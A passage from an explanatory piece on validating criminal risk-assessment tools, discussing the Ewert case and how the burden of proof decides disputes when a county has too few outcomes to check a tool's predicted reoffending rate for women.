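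The government's lawyers in *Ewert* also defended the tools as more objective than clinical judgement. The court answered that if the tools are useful because scientists can validate them, the service has even more reason to make sure they are accurate.

### When there are too few outcomes

When data are scarce, who bears the burden of proof can decide the case. In the small county, the tool predicted a reoffending rate of 30% for women, and the 50 outcomes put the true rate somewhere between 13% and 35%. The women lose if they have to prove the tool wrong, because 30% is within that range, but if the county has to prove that the score is right to within five percentage points, it loses, because the true rate could be as low as 13%.

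The county would need outcomes for about 320 women, or nine years of releases, to estimate the rate to within five points. If the county had to meet a strict burden of proof, it therefore could not score women there for a decade. The tool would stay in use, however wrong it was, if the women had to meet that burden instead.

The Canadian standard of reasonable steps allows a middle course. The county might meet the standard by pooling records with neighbouring counties or by printing the range next to the score. It could also stop giving judges a percentage for women until it has enough outcomes to support one.
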